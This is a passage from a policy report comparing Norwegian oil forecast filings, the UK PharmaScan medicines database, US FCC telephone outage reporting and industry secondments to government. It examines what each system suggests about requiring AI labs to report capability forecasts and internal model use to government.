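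| After four years of production | If forecasts were sound | Bratvold and colleagues (32 fields) | Nesvold and Bratvold (66 fields) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low estimate | 10% | 59% | about 40% |
| Below the expected value | about 50% | 84% | almost 70% |
| Between the low and high estimates | 80% | 31% | about 50% |

### Mistakes or exaggeration?

Bratvold and colleagues considered whether engineers honestly underestimated what could go wrong or inflated forecasts to get their projects approved. They ruled out bad luck because it would have produced errors in both directions. They suspected some exaggeration because shortfalls tended to be larger for fields approved after a period of low oil prices, when a project needs a higher production forecast to look profitable. With a three-year lag, the oil price accounted for 57% of the variation in the average shortfall.

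That evidence is weaker than it looks because the researchers smoothed the shortfalls over time before comparing them with the price, and two slow-moving curves can match by chance. A companion paper, *Field Features Do Not Explain Greenfield Production Forecasting Bias* (Nesvold and Bratvold, 2022), tested 16 features of the 71 fields, including size, geology and the oil price two years before the decision. None of its statistical models predicted a field's shortfall better than guessing the average.

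They also compared the filings with companies' internal development plans for 12 fields and found them almost identical, so operators were giving the state the same forecasts they used themselves. But a company's real internal forecast can still be bad. Companies also need those plans to win approval for their projects, so a team that exaggerated to its own managers would have passed the same exaggeration on to the state.

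The Norwegian Offshore Directorate's own review, *Project execution on the NCS*, is more favourable. It covers 66 projects approved between 2007 and 2018 on the Norwegian continental shelf. About 73% of them kept within 20% of their cost estimate, and 17% overran it by more than 20%. Completed projects started about three and a half months late on average. Taken together, projects approved from 2013 onwards cost 8% less than estimated, although some were still unfinished.

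The Directorate cited the Stavanger finding on production and replied that many fields yield more over their lifetimes than their owners first expected. Reserves have tended to grow in large fields and shrink in small ones. GEO365, a trade publication, reported a consultant's analysis that found about 860 million barrels of upgrades after start-up, mostly in four fields, and 690 million barrels of downgrades.

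Both sides can be right. Nesvold and Bratvold also found that average production had caught up with the forecasts after ten years, but by then companies had usually made large investments not in the original plan. A finance ministry estimating tax income for the next five years needs the early figures, while total reserves matter more for a scenario that runs to 2050.

### Correcting a biased forecast

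A government with a record like this can use it to adjust new forecasts. For each past field, it divides actual production by the expected value the company filed. It then multiplies the expected value filed for a new field by the average of these ratios. Multiplying that same filed value by the 10th and 90th percentile ratios gives new low and high estimates.

For the first four years of production, Nesvold and Bratvold multiply the company's expected value by 0.79 to get an adjusted expected value, by 0.31 to get the low estimate and by 1.13 to get the high estimate. The table applies these multipliers to an invented field as an illustration.

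| Four-year production, million barrels (invented) | Company's filing | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Low estimate | 70 | 31 |
| Expected value | 100 | 79 |
| High estimate | 130 | 113 |

The official now expects about a fifth less oil, and the official's bad case is less than half the company's. The range is also wider, at 82 million barrels instead of 60 million.

Nesvold and Bratvold calculated the multipliers from nine-tenths of the fields and tested them on the rest, repeating this until they had tested every field. The multipliers removed both the optimism and the overconfidence. They did less well in a harder test, where multipliers from fields that started before 2014 left the forecasts for later fields too high because companies had become more optimistic. This kind of correction relies on forecasters being wrong in the same way as before.

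The researchers also built a deliberately crude forecast to test how much the companies' expertise improved accuracy. They took the production curves of 19 abandoned fields and scaled them to the size and expected life of each new field. This forecast was more accurate than the companies' own forecasts and only slightly less accurate than the corrected versions of them. However, it still used the company's estimate of the field's total oil yield. The companies' private information about field size was therefore useful, but their elaborate modelling of how quickly the oil would flow added little.

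Equinor, Norway's largest operator, paid for the 2022 research, which makes it less likely that hostility to the industry explains the unflattering results.

### Would it work for AI labs?

Norway can demand these forecasts because it has unusual power over the companies. The state owns the oil, licenses the operators and holds shares in many fields, as well as about two-thirds of Equinor. For the companies, filing a yearly return is a small burden compared with the benefit of access to the oil. Labs do not need a comparable licence to train a model, and they do not depend on a state-owned resource, so requiring forecasts from them would take a new law, which they would have more reason to oppose.

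Norwegian operators also have fewer secrets from each other than AI labs do. Companies usually own fields jointly, and Equinor is a partner in almost every one, so a competitor often already knows the production plan. Labs do not share their training runs with rivals in this way, and a leaked forecast would harm them more.

A state that knows companies' plans may also use them to restrict the companies. In April 2020, the Norwegian government announced that it would cut oil production to help stabilise the market. By December, output would be 300,000 barrels a day lower than companies had planned, according to the Norwegian Offshore Directorate's *Cutting oil production* (2020). Before forecasting how soon their models could automate AI research, labs would probably want a pledge like EIA's that their forecasts would be used only for statistics.

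Correcting a lab's forecast would be harder than correcting an oil company's, because the direction of the bias is less clear. Oil companies had reason to be optimistic with both their investors and the state. A lab's incentives with investors and regulators conflict, so its past errors could average close to zero and be of little use in predicting the next one. Officials could compare a filing with what the lab tells investors and with its internal plans, as Nesvold and Bratvold did for 12 fields. They could also check its chip orders, since a lab is unlikely to spend billions of dollars on a forecast it does not believe.

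Time horizons grow exponentially, so an official should apply the correction to the number of doublings. Suppose a lab forecasts four doublings in two years, and 80% of the doublings predicted in similar past forecasts occurred. The official should expect 3.2 doublings, which would make the time horizon about 9 times as long instead of 16 times.

Officials could build a record of forecast accuracy faster for AI than for oil, because they could check a one-year capability forecast after one year instead of waiting four years for a field to produce. But they would have far fewer forecasters. Five labs filing one forecast a year would produce 25 results in five years, and those results would not be independent, because a new training technique spreads quickly and can make every lab's forecast too low at once. Labs and government would also have to agree in advance on the test used to check each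 forecast.

Publishing how accurate the forecasts were would be easier than publishing the forecasts themselves. Bratvold and colleagues expressed each field's production as a fraction of its forecast, which let them show how wrong companies had been without disclosing any company's figures. A government could similarly publish the labs' average error without revealing the capability of any lab's internal models.

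The Norwegian calendar would be slow for AI. Operators file in October and the government presents its revised budget in May. A time horizon that doubles every seven months would double between the two. A forecast of the following two years would still be useful after that delay.

A government would also need a simple extrapolation of the public trend in time horizons as a baseline for AI forecasts, like the 19 abandoned fields for oil and gas. If labs' confidential forecasts were no more accurate than this baseline, a foresight unit could stop asking for them and concentrate on the facts behind them, such as training compute and the length of the internal lead.

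## UK medicines: companies report drugs before launch

Drug companies tell the UK's National Health Service (NHS) in confidence about drugs they are still testing, often years before launch, because it is by far their biggest customer in the country. They enter the details in a database called UK PharmaScan, which public bodies use to plan budgets and services. The British government does not own the drugs, whereas Norway owns its oil and can therefore demand forecasts from oil companies.

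The NHS needs this warning because it cannot easily refuse a good new drug. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) judges whether a medicine's benefits justify its cost. Patients in England have a legal right to any medicine that NICE has approved if their clinician thinks it would help them, according to *Promoting better patient outcomes and a healthier population*, a page by the ABPI, the drug industry's trade association. An approval can therefore commit hospitals to a large new cost, and some drugs also need new diagnostic tests or clinics.

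### What companies enter, and when

A company should start entering data three years before it expects a medicine to be available in Britain, or when phase 3 trials begin if that is earlier, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Introducing new medicines in the NHS in the UK* (2025). Phase 3 trials are the large, late trials that usually decide whether a drug gets a licence. The company keeps the record up to date until launch. Companies also enter new uses and new formulations of existing drugs in the database.

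A record covers the medicine and the condition it treats, its trials, the expected dates of the licence application and the licence, and the likely cost to the NHS. Three years ahead, a company often cannot say much about cost, and it can apply for an official list price only in the year before the licence. To allow for this, the Scottish Medicines Consortium, which assesses medicines for Scotland, accepts rough estimates, according to its *Guidance on Horizon Scanning Process* (2024). For example, a company can give a price of £5,000 to £10,000 per patient per year, or "more than £80,000", and can estimate that 40% to 60% of eligible patients will take the drug.

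Companies cannot see each other's records. According to UK PharmaScan's home page, only the manufacturer, NHS England and the horizon-scanning organisations can read an entry, and all of them sign user agreements with confidentiality clauses. In the health services, horizon scanning means finding out early about new treatments. The Department's guide also lists NICE and the medicines regulator, the MHRA, among the users.

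The UK's confidentiality promises to drug companies are weaker than those that protect answers to US energy surveys, where an employee who leaks a company's answer can go to prison. Under the *2024 Voluntary Scheme for Branded Medicines Pricing, Access and Growth*, the Department of Health and Social Care will use its "best endeavours" to protect sensitive information. It may still pass the information to certain other bodies, and a public body that receives a freedom-of-information request decides alone whether an exemption applies. In *Use of Pharmaceutical Company Data* (2026), the Welsh medicines centre AWTTC goes further, promising never to release commercially sensitive information in answer to such a request. Welsh NHS staff who read its forecasts sign a confidentiality agreement every year, and AWTTC can refuse further access to anyone who breaks it.

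### From a database entry to a hospital budget

The NIHR Innovation Observatory is the national horizon-scanning centre and briefs NICE on coming drugs. *Horizon Scanning Methods for Identification of New and Repurposed Medicines* (Khan, Fairbairn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Observatory's staff search trial registers, industry databases and medical databases, both manually and with automated tools, and add information from companies and the news. They track each medicine in an internal database, and a change in its status can trigger a notice to the bodies that need to know. NICE uses horizon scanning to schedule its assessments, and NHS England uses it to plan services.

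Scotland goes furthest in turning company reports into a usable forecast. Since 2005, the Scottish Medicines Consortium has written an annual report, *Forward Look*, for the regional boards that run the NHS there. It covers medicines that companies expect to launch between July of that year and the following June. In December, the Consortium sends a form to companies whose drugs are not in PharmaScan. In April or May, it tells each company which of its medicines will be in the report. The company fills in a second form for any medicine likely to add more than £500,000 a year to Scotland's drug bill or to need major changes in services. Clinicians check the estimates over the summer, and the Consortium sends the report to named executives in October, in time for the annual budget. It issues corrections in three updates a year.

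The report is a spreadsheet, so a board can change the number of patients or the rate of uptake to fit its own area. The Consortium warns that the totals may be a "worst case scenario", because some drugs launch late or never and the Consortium rejects others. Boards can therefore reduce the totals with a "modifying factor". In an invented example, the listed drugs would cost a board £10 million. If the board expects drugs that launch on time to make up three-quarters of that cost, and expects the Consortium to accept four-fifths of those by cost, it would budget £6 million. This adjustment is a cruder version of the correction that researchers worked out for Norwegian oil forecasts.

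### Why companies take part

Telling NICE about a drug late can delay a company's sales. NICE starts its assessment before the company applies for a licence and aims to publish its guidance within three months of the licence. Late notice gives it less time to prepare, while the drug's patent keeps running. Pharmaphorum's *Changes to UK's VPAG* explains that without NICE approval, the NHS has no duty to fund the drug routinely, and clinicians usually have to request it for individual patients. The database is free to companies and saves them work, because a single entry reaches several public bodies. According to the Scottish Medicines Consortium's *Company Medicine Profile*, a company with a complete and current PharmaScan record need only answer the highlighted questions on the Scottish form.

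The government also uses its drug-pricing agreements with the industry. Under these five-year deals, companies repay part of their NHS revenue from branded medicines so that the total bill grows at an agreed rate. In November 2023, the government forecast a repayment rate of 15.1% on newer medicines for most of 2024, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's summary of the deal, *2024 voluntary scheme for branded medicines pricing, access and growth* (2023).

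The Department of Health and Social Care's *Voluntary Scheme for Branded Medicines Pricing and Access*, which took effect in 2019, required members to commit to providing "timely, accurate and comprehensive" information on products in development, but set no deadline. It acknowledged "areas for improvement" even after an earlier agreement had tried to extend the use of PharmaScan, the database that holds this information. Under the more precise 2024 agreement, members aim to create a record at least three years before the expected licence, include their plans for applying to regulators, and update the record if those plans change. They also pay for a new version of the database, which was due within three years. In February 2026, a trade press headline still described the new version as expected (Bruce, 2026, *Drug Database Revamp Expected To Future Proof UK Horizon Scanning*).

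These commitments have little legal force. The 2024 agreement is not a binding contract, and a company can stay out of it and pay under a compulsory scheme instead. Companies under either scheme can negotiate the same special pricing deals with the NHS. Under the 2019 agreement, the Department could remove a member that "materially fails to comply", but removal would be a drastic response to a late database entry. A company's wish to sell puts more pressure on it to comply, but this is not always enough. Pharmaphorum describes cases where companies declined NICE's invitation to submit a drug.

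### Missing records and optimistic dates

Public bodies still have to fill gaps in PharmaScan. AWTTC and the Scottish Medicines Consortium ask companies directly when a medicine has no PharmaScan record, and the Consortium urges all companies to register. The MHRA keeps its own file on companies' pipelines and compares it with PharmaScan to check that the information is complete and accurate, according to MHRA's *Medicines Pipeline data*. This check is useful, but it means a company may still report the same drug more than once, which the shared database was supposed to prevent.

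Official statistics on the 2024 agreement count the companies registered and the types of data they enter, according to pharmaphorum's *Missing metrics on the UK's VPAG*. The database held nearly 10% more records in December 2025 than in April 2024, according to pharmaphorum's *Highlights from the UK's December 2025 VPAG metrics*. Companies may be reporting more of their drugs, or they may have more drugs to report. These statistics don't measure the share of new medicines that had a record three years before launch.

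The best test of companies' forecasts is an older study, *Accuracy of pharmaceutical company licensing predictions* (Doos, Ward and colleagues, 2016). It used the confidential files of the Innovation Observatory's predecessor, whose staff contacted companies directly and also had access to PharmaScan. Between 2009 and 2013, European regulators licensed 194 new drugs or new uses of drugs that were eligible for the study. The files held a company's predicted licensing date for 123 of them (63%).

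Doos and colleagues counted a predicted date as accurate if it was within a month of the real one. Companies accurately predicted 44% of their licence application dates but only 24% of the dates on which they would receive the licence. A company largely controls when it applies, but the regulator may ask for more evidence before deciding. More than half of the predicted licence dates were too early. For new drugs, the early predictions were wrong by 10.4 months on average, and the late ones by 4.8 months.

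| Time from prediction to actual licence | Predictions | Accurate | Too early | Too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 6 months | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 7 to 12 months | 12 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 13 to 24 months | 44 | 11 | 20 | 13 |
| More than 24 months | 45 | 9 | 30 | 6 |

Doos and colleagues write in their abstract that almost two-thirds of the predictions from the last two years before a licence were accurate. Their table, summarised above, shows that 17 out of 63 were, or 27%. The abstract's figure is the share of all accurate predictions that were made in those two years. Accuracy improved only slightly as the licence approached, from 20% for predictions made more than two years ahead to 27% for later ones. Optimism fell more, with 67% of the long-range predictions giving too early a date, compared with 46% of the later ones.

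A one-month margin is strict for a health board that budgets by the year, and the study missed later corrections because it used the last prediction before the centre produced its own report. But it included only drugs that eventually got a licence. Planners' lists also include drugs that will fail, so companies' forecasts are less reliable in practice than these results suggest.

Companies are also too optimistic about sales. *Assessing the Accuracy of Sales Forecasts Submitted by Pharmaceutical Companies* compared forecasts that companies gave Austria's public health insurers with actual sales over the next three years. Forecasts were too high for 60.8% of products, and the median forecast was 33% too high. A company asking an insurer to pay for a drug has some reason to understate sales, so that the insurer expects a smaller bill. These errors therefore look more like optimism than an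 attempt to mislead.

### Pooling information between countries

Horizon scanning is expensive for a small country. Nine European countries share the cost through the International Horizon Scanning Initiative, which began in 2019 and has run a joint database since 2022. Software collects the data and people check it, according to the Initiative's *Quality Management*. The Initiative also commissions reports on drugs that medical experts expect to have a large effect on health systems.

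Companies have less reason to help this system than to help PharmaScan. One of this system's aims is to use data to drive price reductions, according to *International Horizon Scanning Initiative*, a page by the NCPE, Ireland's centre for assessing the cost of medicines. PharmaScan offers companies easier access to the British market, according to its home page. The British bodies care about prices too, but companies can see a benefit in filling in the form.

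### Why a training run is harder to track than a drug trial

Horizon scanners can follow drug development through public records, without a company's help. Every clinical trial in Britain must appear on a public register, according to *Clinical trials for medicines*, the government's guidance. A company must notify the MHRA at least three months before it applies to license a new drug, and the MHRA then decides within 210 assessment days. PharmaScan adds expected dates, patient numbers and costs for drugs that outsiders often already know about. Companies also know that officials can check their entries against the register.

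Labs do not have to register training runs, and they can use a finished model internally without outside approval. If a lab left a model out of an AI version of PharmaScan, officials might never notice. The International Horizon Scanning Initiative's approach would not solve this problem, because software can only collect what is public, and Costa's audit showed that labs publish little about their closed models.

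The start of a large training run is the nearest equivalent to phase 3, since it has a date and costs a lot. But by phase 3 a company has usually settled on its drug, and the main uncertainties are whether it works and when it will get a licence. A lab can greatly improve a model through reinforcement learning after the main run, so the start date is less informative about the product. A three-year deadline would also make no sense, because if time horizons double every seven months, they grow about 35-fold in three years, and a lab could say almost nothing specific about a model that far away.

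A workable entry would start when the lab commits chips to a training run. It could give the planned compute, the expected finish date, a range for the model's time horizon, and whether the lab plans to sell the model or keep it. The Scottish practice of accepting ranges would suit labs because, like drug companies, they cannot know their results in advance. Doos and colleagues' results suggest that labs would predict the start of a run, which they control, more accurately than a release, which depends on safety tests.

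Secrecy would be harder to arrange for AI than for medicines. A drug company normally holds a patent by the time it enters a drug in PharmaScan, so a rival that learned the launch date still could not sell a copy. Labs depend more on trade secrets. Scotland sends its report to several executives in each health board and shows parts of it to clinicians. In an AI version, only industry-wide figures could safely go to that many people, while a few officials read the individual entries.

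### Do governments buy enough AI?

Drug companies have a reason to give the NHS information, because a drug that it does not fund has few British customers. No government is that important a customer for AI labs, which sell to businesses and the public and also profit from internal models by using them for research. Governments also often buy AI as part of other software, from a supplier that may know no more about the lab's next model than they do.

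A government could still require labs to make entries in a confidential register as a condition of its contracts. Each lab would weigh the value of those contracts against the risk of a leak, and a small country's contracts might not be worth that risk. Several countries that imposed the same condition would together be a more important customer. Governments already share this kind of work through the International Horizon Scanning Initiative, although its members pool information, not purchases.

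Even a large buyer would mostly get early notice of products for sale, such as the next public model. A lab would have no commercial reason to mention a model it did not plan to release, like Anthropic's "Model 2". A government that wants to know about such models can pay labs directly for the information, as the Pentagon does when it contracts with them for risk forecasts.

Drug companies also gain when the NHS is ready for a new medicine, because doctors can prescribe it sooner. Labs gain less from a prepared government, since anyone with an internet connection can use a new model on the day of release. The exception is a model with dangerous abilities, such as finding flaws in widely used software. If criminals used it before public bodies had repaired their systems, the lab would share the blame. Labs therefore have a reason to warn governments about such models voluntarily. Even a few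 months' notice would let a foresight unit estimate how far the public record lags behind the labs in that one field.

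## US telephone networks: from voluntary to compulsory outage reports

British drug companies report to PharmaScan mostly by choice, and public bodies still have to chase missing records. American telephone companies have reported outages under both voluntary and compulsory systems, so the two can be compared within one industry. From 1992, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) required companies with fixed telephone lines to report serious outages. Mobile, satellite and cable companies had no such duty. The FCC asked the industry to run voluntary reporting trials for them between 1999 and 2003, but in 2004 it abandoned the voluntary approach and made their reports compulsory too.

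### What the first reports were for

In 1991, faults in the system that sets up telephone calls blocked communications on both the East and West coasts for long periods. The FCC responded with the 1992 rule. The FCC's *New Part 4 of the Commission's Rules Concerning Disruptions to Communications* (2004), the order that extended the duty to other companies, describes the rule as it worked by then. A carrier had to report any outage that lasted at least 30 minutes and could affect at least 30,000 customers. Within 30 days, it had to explain the root cause and assess how well the industry's recognised practices had worked.

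Anyone could read the reports. An advisory council of industry members, set up by the FCC, used them to write voluntary "best practices", such as keeping duplicate power supplies and signalling links in separate places. When the reports showed that a kind of failure was becoming more common, a team of engineers studied it. One team added 29 practices on damaged cables to the 26 that already existed, another wrote 26 on mistakes in procedure, and a third wrote three on faults in network timing.

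The effect on reliability is harder to establish. The Department of Homeland Security told the FCC that this work had led to "vast improvements in system reliability", but the FCC itself cited the number of practices rather than a fall in outages. CTIA, the mobile industry's trade association, argued that less than 5% of the practices came from compulsory reports. The FCC replied that nobody had explained this figure. The three teams' 58 new practices alone would be about 7% of the 777 then in existence, and the council's original 175 had also drawn on outage data. Neither side's count shows how many failures the practices prevented.

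### The voluntary trials

By the end of 2003, Americans had nearly 159 million mobile subscriptions, compared with 181 million fixed lines, but the FCC had no reliable record of mobile outages. Companies had helped to design the voluntary reporting trials, including the rules to keep their reports confidential, but fewer than three dozen agreed to enrol.

In one phase, the organisers asked 28 companies to file each month either an outage report or a statement that they had nothing to report. On average, 17.5 of them did (63%). Participation rose to 23 companies in the third quarter of 2003 and fell to about 19 in the fourth. These figures overstate the trial's success, because a company could count as taking part without describing any outages, and most reports left critical fields blank. A group representing business customers complained that companies did not have to state whether an outage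 involved mobile or satellite service, so nobody could judge how reliable either was. The FCC knew of no new or improved practice that had resulted from the mobile trials.

When the FCC proposed compulsory reports, the companies offered a new voluntary scheme, the Industry-Led Outage Reporting Initiative. Several told the FCC that it was already receiving the scheme's reports. The FCC replied that it had received none, and that a staff member who tried to attend a meeting had been asked to leave. The industry's standards body named 53 participants in the scheme and two related committees, but only 33 of them were telephone or other communications providers. The FCC compared these 33 with the 4,748 interstate carriers and concluded that less than 1% were involved. That comparison is unfair because it counts a small rural company the same as a national one, and the 33 probably served a much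 larger share of customers. But the scheme's supporters did not show which of the 33 had filed reports, or how complete the reports were.

New York City and two associations of local governments attributed the poor results to a free-rider problem. A company that reports an outage pays for the work and risks bad publicity, while most of the benefit goes to emergency planners and the public, so each company is better off leaving the reporting to others. *Statement of Commissioner Michael J. Copps* supported mandatory reporting on the ground that voluntary methods had not given the FCC the information it needed for homeland security.

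This was not a controlled experiment, because the two groups of companies ran different kinds of network and the FCC judged the compulsory reports by their usefulness, not by counting blank fields. Still, the voluntary trials had the regulator's active encouragement, promises of secrecy and four years to improve.

### Security, competitors and paperwork

Most private companies that responded opposed compulsory reporting, though most accepted that the FCC needed to know about major outages. One objection was that reports would show terrorists where networks were weak. Companies pointed to a 2002 law that protects information they give voluntarily to the Department of Homeland Security. Cingular, a mobile company, argued that the FCC could not legally keep secret anything it had forced companies to disclose.

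The FCC disagreed. The 2002 law did not limit its other powers to collect information, and freedom-of-information law already let agencies withhold commercial information whose release would cause substantial competitive harm. The FCC decided to presume that all outage reports were confidential, which reversed its own policy. In 1992 it had dismissed the fear that open reports would help saboteurs, but it changed its view after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Open reports had let carriers and equipment makers learn directly from each other's failures. Now the FCC had to analyse the reports itself and give the industry's reliability committees the findings without the sensitive details.

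Keeping outage reports secret also addressed the complaint that competitors had used them in their marketing. Mobile companies also argued that competition already gave them every reason to prevent outages and study their causes. That may be true, but competition also gives a company a reason to hide its outages.

The companies did persuade the FCC to simplify the initial report. The FCC had proposed requiring companies to file a detailed report within two hours of discovering an outage. Verizon objected that this would take people away from repairs, and rural carriers estimated that the form would take five hours to fill in. The FCC instead adopted the companies' alternative, a short notice followed by two fuller reports.

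### The threshold and the deadlines

The new rule measured outages in user-minutes instead of customers. User-minutes are the number of people an outage could affect multiplied by its length in minutes. A company must report an outage that lasts at least 30 minutes and reaches 900,000 user-minutes. The FCC made the change because carriers had counted a business with tens of thousands of telephone lines as one customer. The old rule also missed every outage below 30,000 customers, however long it lasted, and more than 80% of the country's telephone switches served fewer than 30,000 telephone numbers.

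Verizon reported that about 300,000 telephone lines lost service when the World Trade Center was destroyed. Counting one user per line, the outage would have reached the reporting threshold of 900,000 user-minutes after three minutes. But a company need not report an outage until it has lasted 30 minutes, by which time this one would have reached 9 million user-minutes. Outages affecting fewer than 30,000 users take longer than 30 minutes to reach the threshold.

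| Users affected | Time to reach 900,000 user-minutes | Reportable after |
|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 3 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 30,000 | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 5,000 | 3 hours | 3 hours |
| 1,000 | 15 hours | 15 hours |

The eCFR's *Disruptions to Communications*, in the online edition of US federal regulations, sets the deadlines. A telephone company must notify the FCC within two hours of discovering a reportable outage, giving little more than the time, the place, a brief description and a contact. It must file an initial report within 72 hours and a final one within 30 days. The person who files the final report must swear that it is true and have authority to bind the company. Internet calling companies have up to 24 hours to give notice of most outages.

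The rule provides alternatives for companies that cannot count the people affected. A mobile company multiplies the number of disabled cell sites by its average number of users per site. Satellite operators often do not know how many people use a given satellite, so they must report the failure of certain components, such as a transponder (the part that relays signals), if it lasts at least 30 minutes.

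The FCC later moved from voluntary to compulsory reporting a second time. In 2007, after Hurricane Katrina, it opened a separate system in which companies could file daily reports on their networks during disasters. According to the FCC's *Resilient Networks* (2026), the agency made those reports compulsory for most telephone companies in 2024. Reporting remained voluntary for satellite companies, and none has ever filed. This is limited evidence against voluntary reporting, since no disaster has yet hit satellite service in particular. One large mobile company has volunteered detailed maps since 2017, and the FCC decided to keep such maps optional.

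In the same order, the FCC abolished the final disaster report, in which companies estimated when service would return. It found that these estimates were often wrong and led officials to send help to the wrong places. Norway's researchers could correct oil companies' forecasts because they had a long record of similar errors, but repair times depend more on one-off problems, such as whether technicians can reach the damage.

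### Getting the reports to other agencies

From 2004, the FCC passed each report to the Department of Homeland Security as soon as it arrived. The Department had wanted the reports to go to its coordinating centre for telecommunications, where company staff worked alongside officials. The Department could choose what to share with other agencies. State agencies that dealt with the same outages had no direct access to the FCC's database.

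The Department had suggested in 2004 that states should get the information. The FCC proposed giving them direct access in 2015, agreed in principle in 2016 and adopted a rule in March 2021 that was to take effect on 30 September 2022. The FCC's *Disruptions to Communications* (2021) reports that Massachusetts officials believed direct access would have given them timely information about a recent telephone outage and spared companies from answering the same questions from several agencies.

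The 2021 rule opened the database to federal, state, tribal and territorial agencies under several conditions:

- The agency must have a "need to know", which means official duties in preparing for or responding to events that threaten public safety.
- It can see only outages in its own jurisdiction, normally through no more than five user accounts, and those users must take security training every year.
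- It may pass confidential information to outsiders only for a specific emergency that is under way or imminent, and it answers for any leak by those who receive it.
- It may publish only anonymous totals that combine at least four companies.

An agency that breaks the terms can lose its access. Local governments cannot have accounts and must rely on an agency that has one, according to NATOA's *FCC Releases Order to Allow Sharing of Communications Outage Information*. By August 2025, only 22 agencies had applied for and received direct access, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Adopted DIRS FNPRM and Order on Reconsideration* (2025). By then, the FCC was asking how to make access easier.

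A foresight unit would probably not qualify under such a rule, because it studies what could happen over several years and doesn't run emergency services. Even a unit that qualified could use the reports only for public safety, not to forecast the industry. Limiting access to an agency's own jurisdiction would also hinder a British or OECD unit that wanted figures from American companies.

The four-company minimum would also be awkward for AI, where only three or four labs may be near the frontier. Unlike the p-percent rule, it would keep any total covering only three firms secret, whatever their sizes.

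The simplest solution is to name forecasting as a permitted use when the government first writes the reporting rule. Companies then know who will read their reports, and the foresight unit does not have to spend years negotiating for access, as the states did. If labs objected to more readers, the regulator's analysts could do the calculations the unit requested and share only the results. That would be slower, and the unit would have to know in advance what to ask.

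### No unit and no witnesses

A telephone company that conceals an outage risks being caught, because customers and emergency call centres notice when calls fail. A lab could hide an improvement in an internal model more easily, because only its staff can see it. The free-rider problem would also be worse for labs. Telephone companies got better engineering advice from pooling their reports, while a lab that told forecasters about an unreleased model would mostly attract scrutiny that its silent rivals avoided.

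Telephone companies can also measure outages in a shared unit, the user-minute, which means much the same on any network, but there is no such unit for AI capability. The FCC's two-hour clock starts when a company discovers an outage. A gain in AI capability has no equivalent moment, because a lab tests a model repeatedly during training and its scores may rise a little each time. Some governments now require AI developers to report safety incidents, which are closer to outages, but these reports cover failures rather than progress.

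The satellite rule suggests a way around this. Where the FCC could not measure the effect of a failure, it listed events that companies had to report. A government could likewise require labs to report when they start a training run above a set size or first use a new model in their own research. Notice of first use would be especially useful to a forecaster. If a lab reported that it had started using a model on 1 March and began selling it on 1 September, the forecaster could estimate the internal lead at six months. If the lab never sold the model, the forecaster would at least know how long it had been in use.

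The three-step timetable would suit such events. A lab could give the date and the model's name within a few days, and file its test results a month later, after checking them. The delay would make little difference to a forecaster.

Labs would have reasons to read the definitions narrowly, as telephone companies did with the word "customer". A lab could call a much better model an update to an old one and report nothing. This would be riskier if every lab had to file a monthly return that either reported an event or declared that there had been none, because an executive would have to sign a false statement. Officials could also spot a missing return more easily among five labs than among thousands of carriers. But the telephone trial covered only 28 companies, and in an average month more than a third of them filed nothing, so labs would need to face penalties for failing to file as well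 as for false answers.

The list of events would need frequent revision. The 1992 rule left out mobile phones for 12 years. In 2021 the FCC acknowledged that its outage rules still did not cover broadband, which it had proposed adding five years earlier. An AI rule that took as long to update could miss several generations of models, so the agency in charge would need the power to change the list without a new law.

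## Company staff on secondment to government

The FCC learned of telephone network failures from outage reports, but officials also needed people who could get the networks repaired. For repairs, the US government had relied since 1984 on an office where telephone company staff worked beside officials. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the part of the intelligence agency GCHQ that protects the country's computer networks, also borrows company staff, and both governments have begun to recruit AI engineers in similar ways. Borrowed engineers can explain things that government forms don't cover, but they must still keep their employer's secrets and often own its shares.

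### The National Coordinating Center

For most of the twentieth century AT&T ran most of the American telephone system, so a federal agency that needed a line restored had one company to call. The government lost that single point of contact after AT&T agreed in 1982 to give up its local telephone companies, according to the National Communications System's *Guide to Understanding the National Coordinating Center for Telecommunications* (2001). NSTAC, a committee of industry executives that advises the President on telecommunications, recommended a joint body to fill that role. That body, the National Coordinating Center, opened on 3 January 1984, two days after the break-up took effect.

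By March 2001, seven companies, including AT&T and Verizon, had resident representatives who regularly worked at the center. Eight other organisations, such as Cisco, sent someone occasionally. The government provided the premises, and the companies paid for their own people.

In an emergency, the center assessed the damage and coordinated repair of the lines the government needed most. The representatives mostly acted as coordinators. Each had access to databases on the state of their company's network and could quickly reach someone with authority to commit its staff and equipment. Between emergencies, they helped plan and run exercises.

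Every company that joined the center's information-sharing arrangements signed an agreement restricting what the center could pass on and to whom. The restrictions also covered any analysis the center derived from the company's information. A company therefore kept control of its information after sharing it, which it could not do with the FCC's compulsory reports.

The official reviews were favorable, but they came from NSTAC, an interested party. NSTAC reviewed the center several times in the late 1990s and suggested it as a model for other industries. In May 2006 it recommended changes to address problems in the response to Hurricane Katrina, along with a plan for the next one to five years. According to NSTAC, 44 companies and 24 agencies relied on the center by February 2008, and 13 of those companies had executives on the committee. Companies kept sending staff at their own expense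 for more than two decades, which is better evidence of the center's value.

Companies had good reason to be open about a broken cable, because they wanted it repaired too, but less reason to talk about weaknesses that nobody had yet found. The government set up a separate arrangement for those.

### The exchanges on network security

In 1990, officials and NSTAC were worried about hackers and set up two linked groups called the Network Security Information Exchanges, one for agencies and one for companies. From June 1991 the groups met together about every two months. Members described intrusions, flaws in their software and attackers' methods, most of which a company would rather hide from customers and rivals.

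Organisations had to sign a confidentiality agreement, and their representatives needed Secret security clearance. The exchanges sorted information into three levels. Representatives could share N-1 information only with each other, N-2 with colleagues who needed it, and N-3 outside the member organisations. Most discussion took place at N-2. Staff kept a database of known flaws and removed anything that could identify the company that had reported one.

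Agencies sometimes found these terms hard to accept. The FCC at first refused to sign the confidentiality agreement but later signed it. The Department of Energy asked to join in 1997 but never signed or named a representative. Signing limits how an agency can use what it hears, which matters most to a regulator.

The exchanges deliberately started with ten companies. When NSTAC opened them to all its member companies in 1997, 11 joined, but some never named a representative and others came only occasionally. The National Communications System concluded that trust between individuals did more than written rules to make people share information, and the representatives doubted that the model would work with a much larger group. There are few enough frontier AI labs to keep a similar exchange small.

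Many companies belonged to both the coordinating center and the exchanges, but they usually sent different people to each. The center needed people who could get things done inside their firms, while the exchanges needed security specialists. A foresight unit would have to be just as particular about whom it borrows, because a lab's government-relations staff are the easiest to borrow and may know little about its experiments.

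### Industry 100

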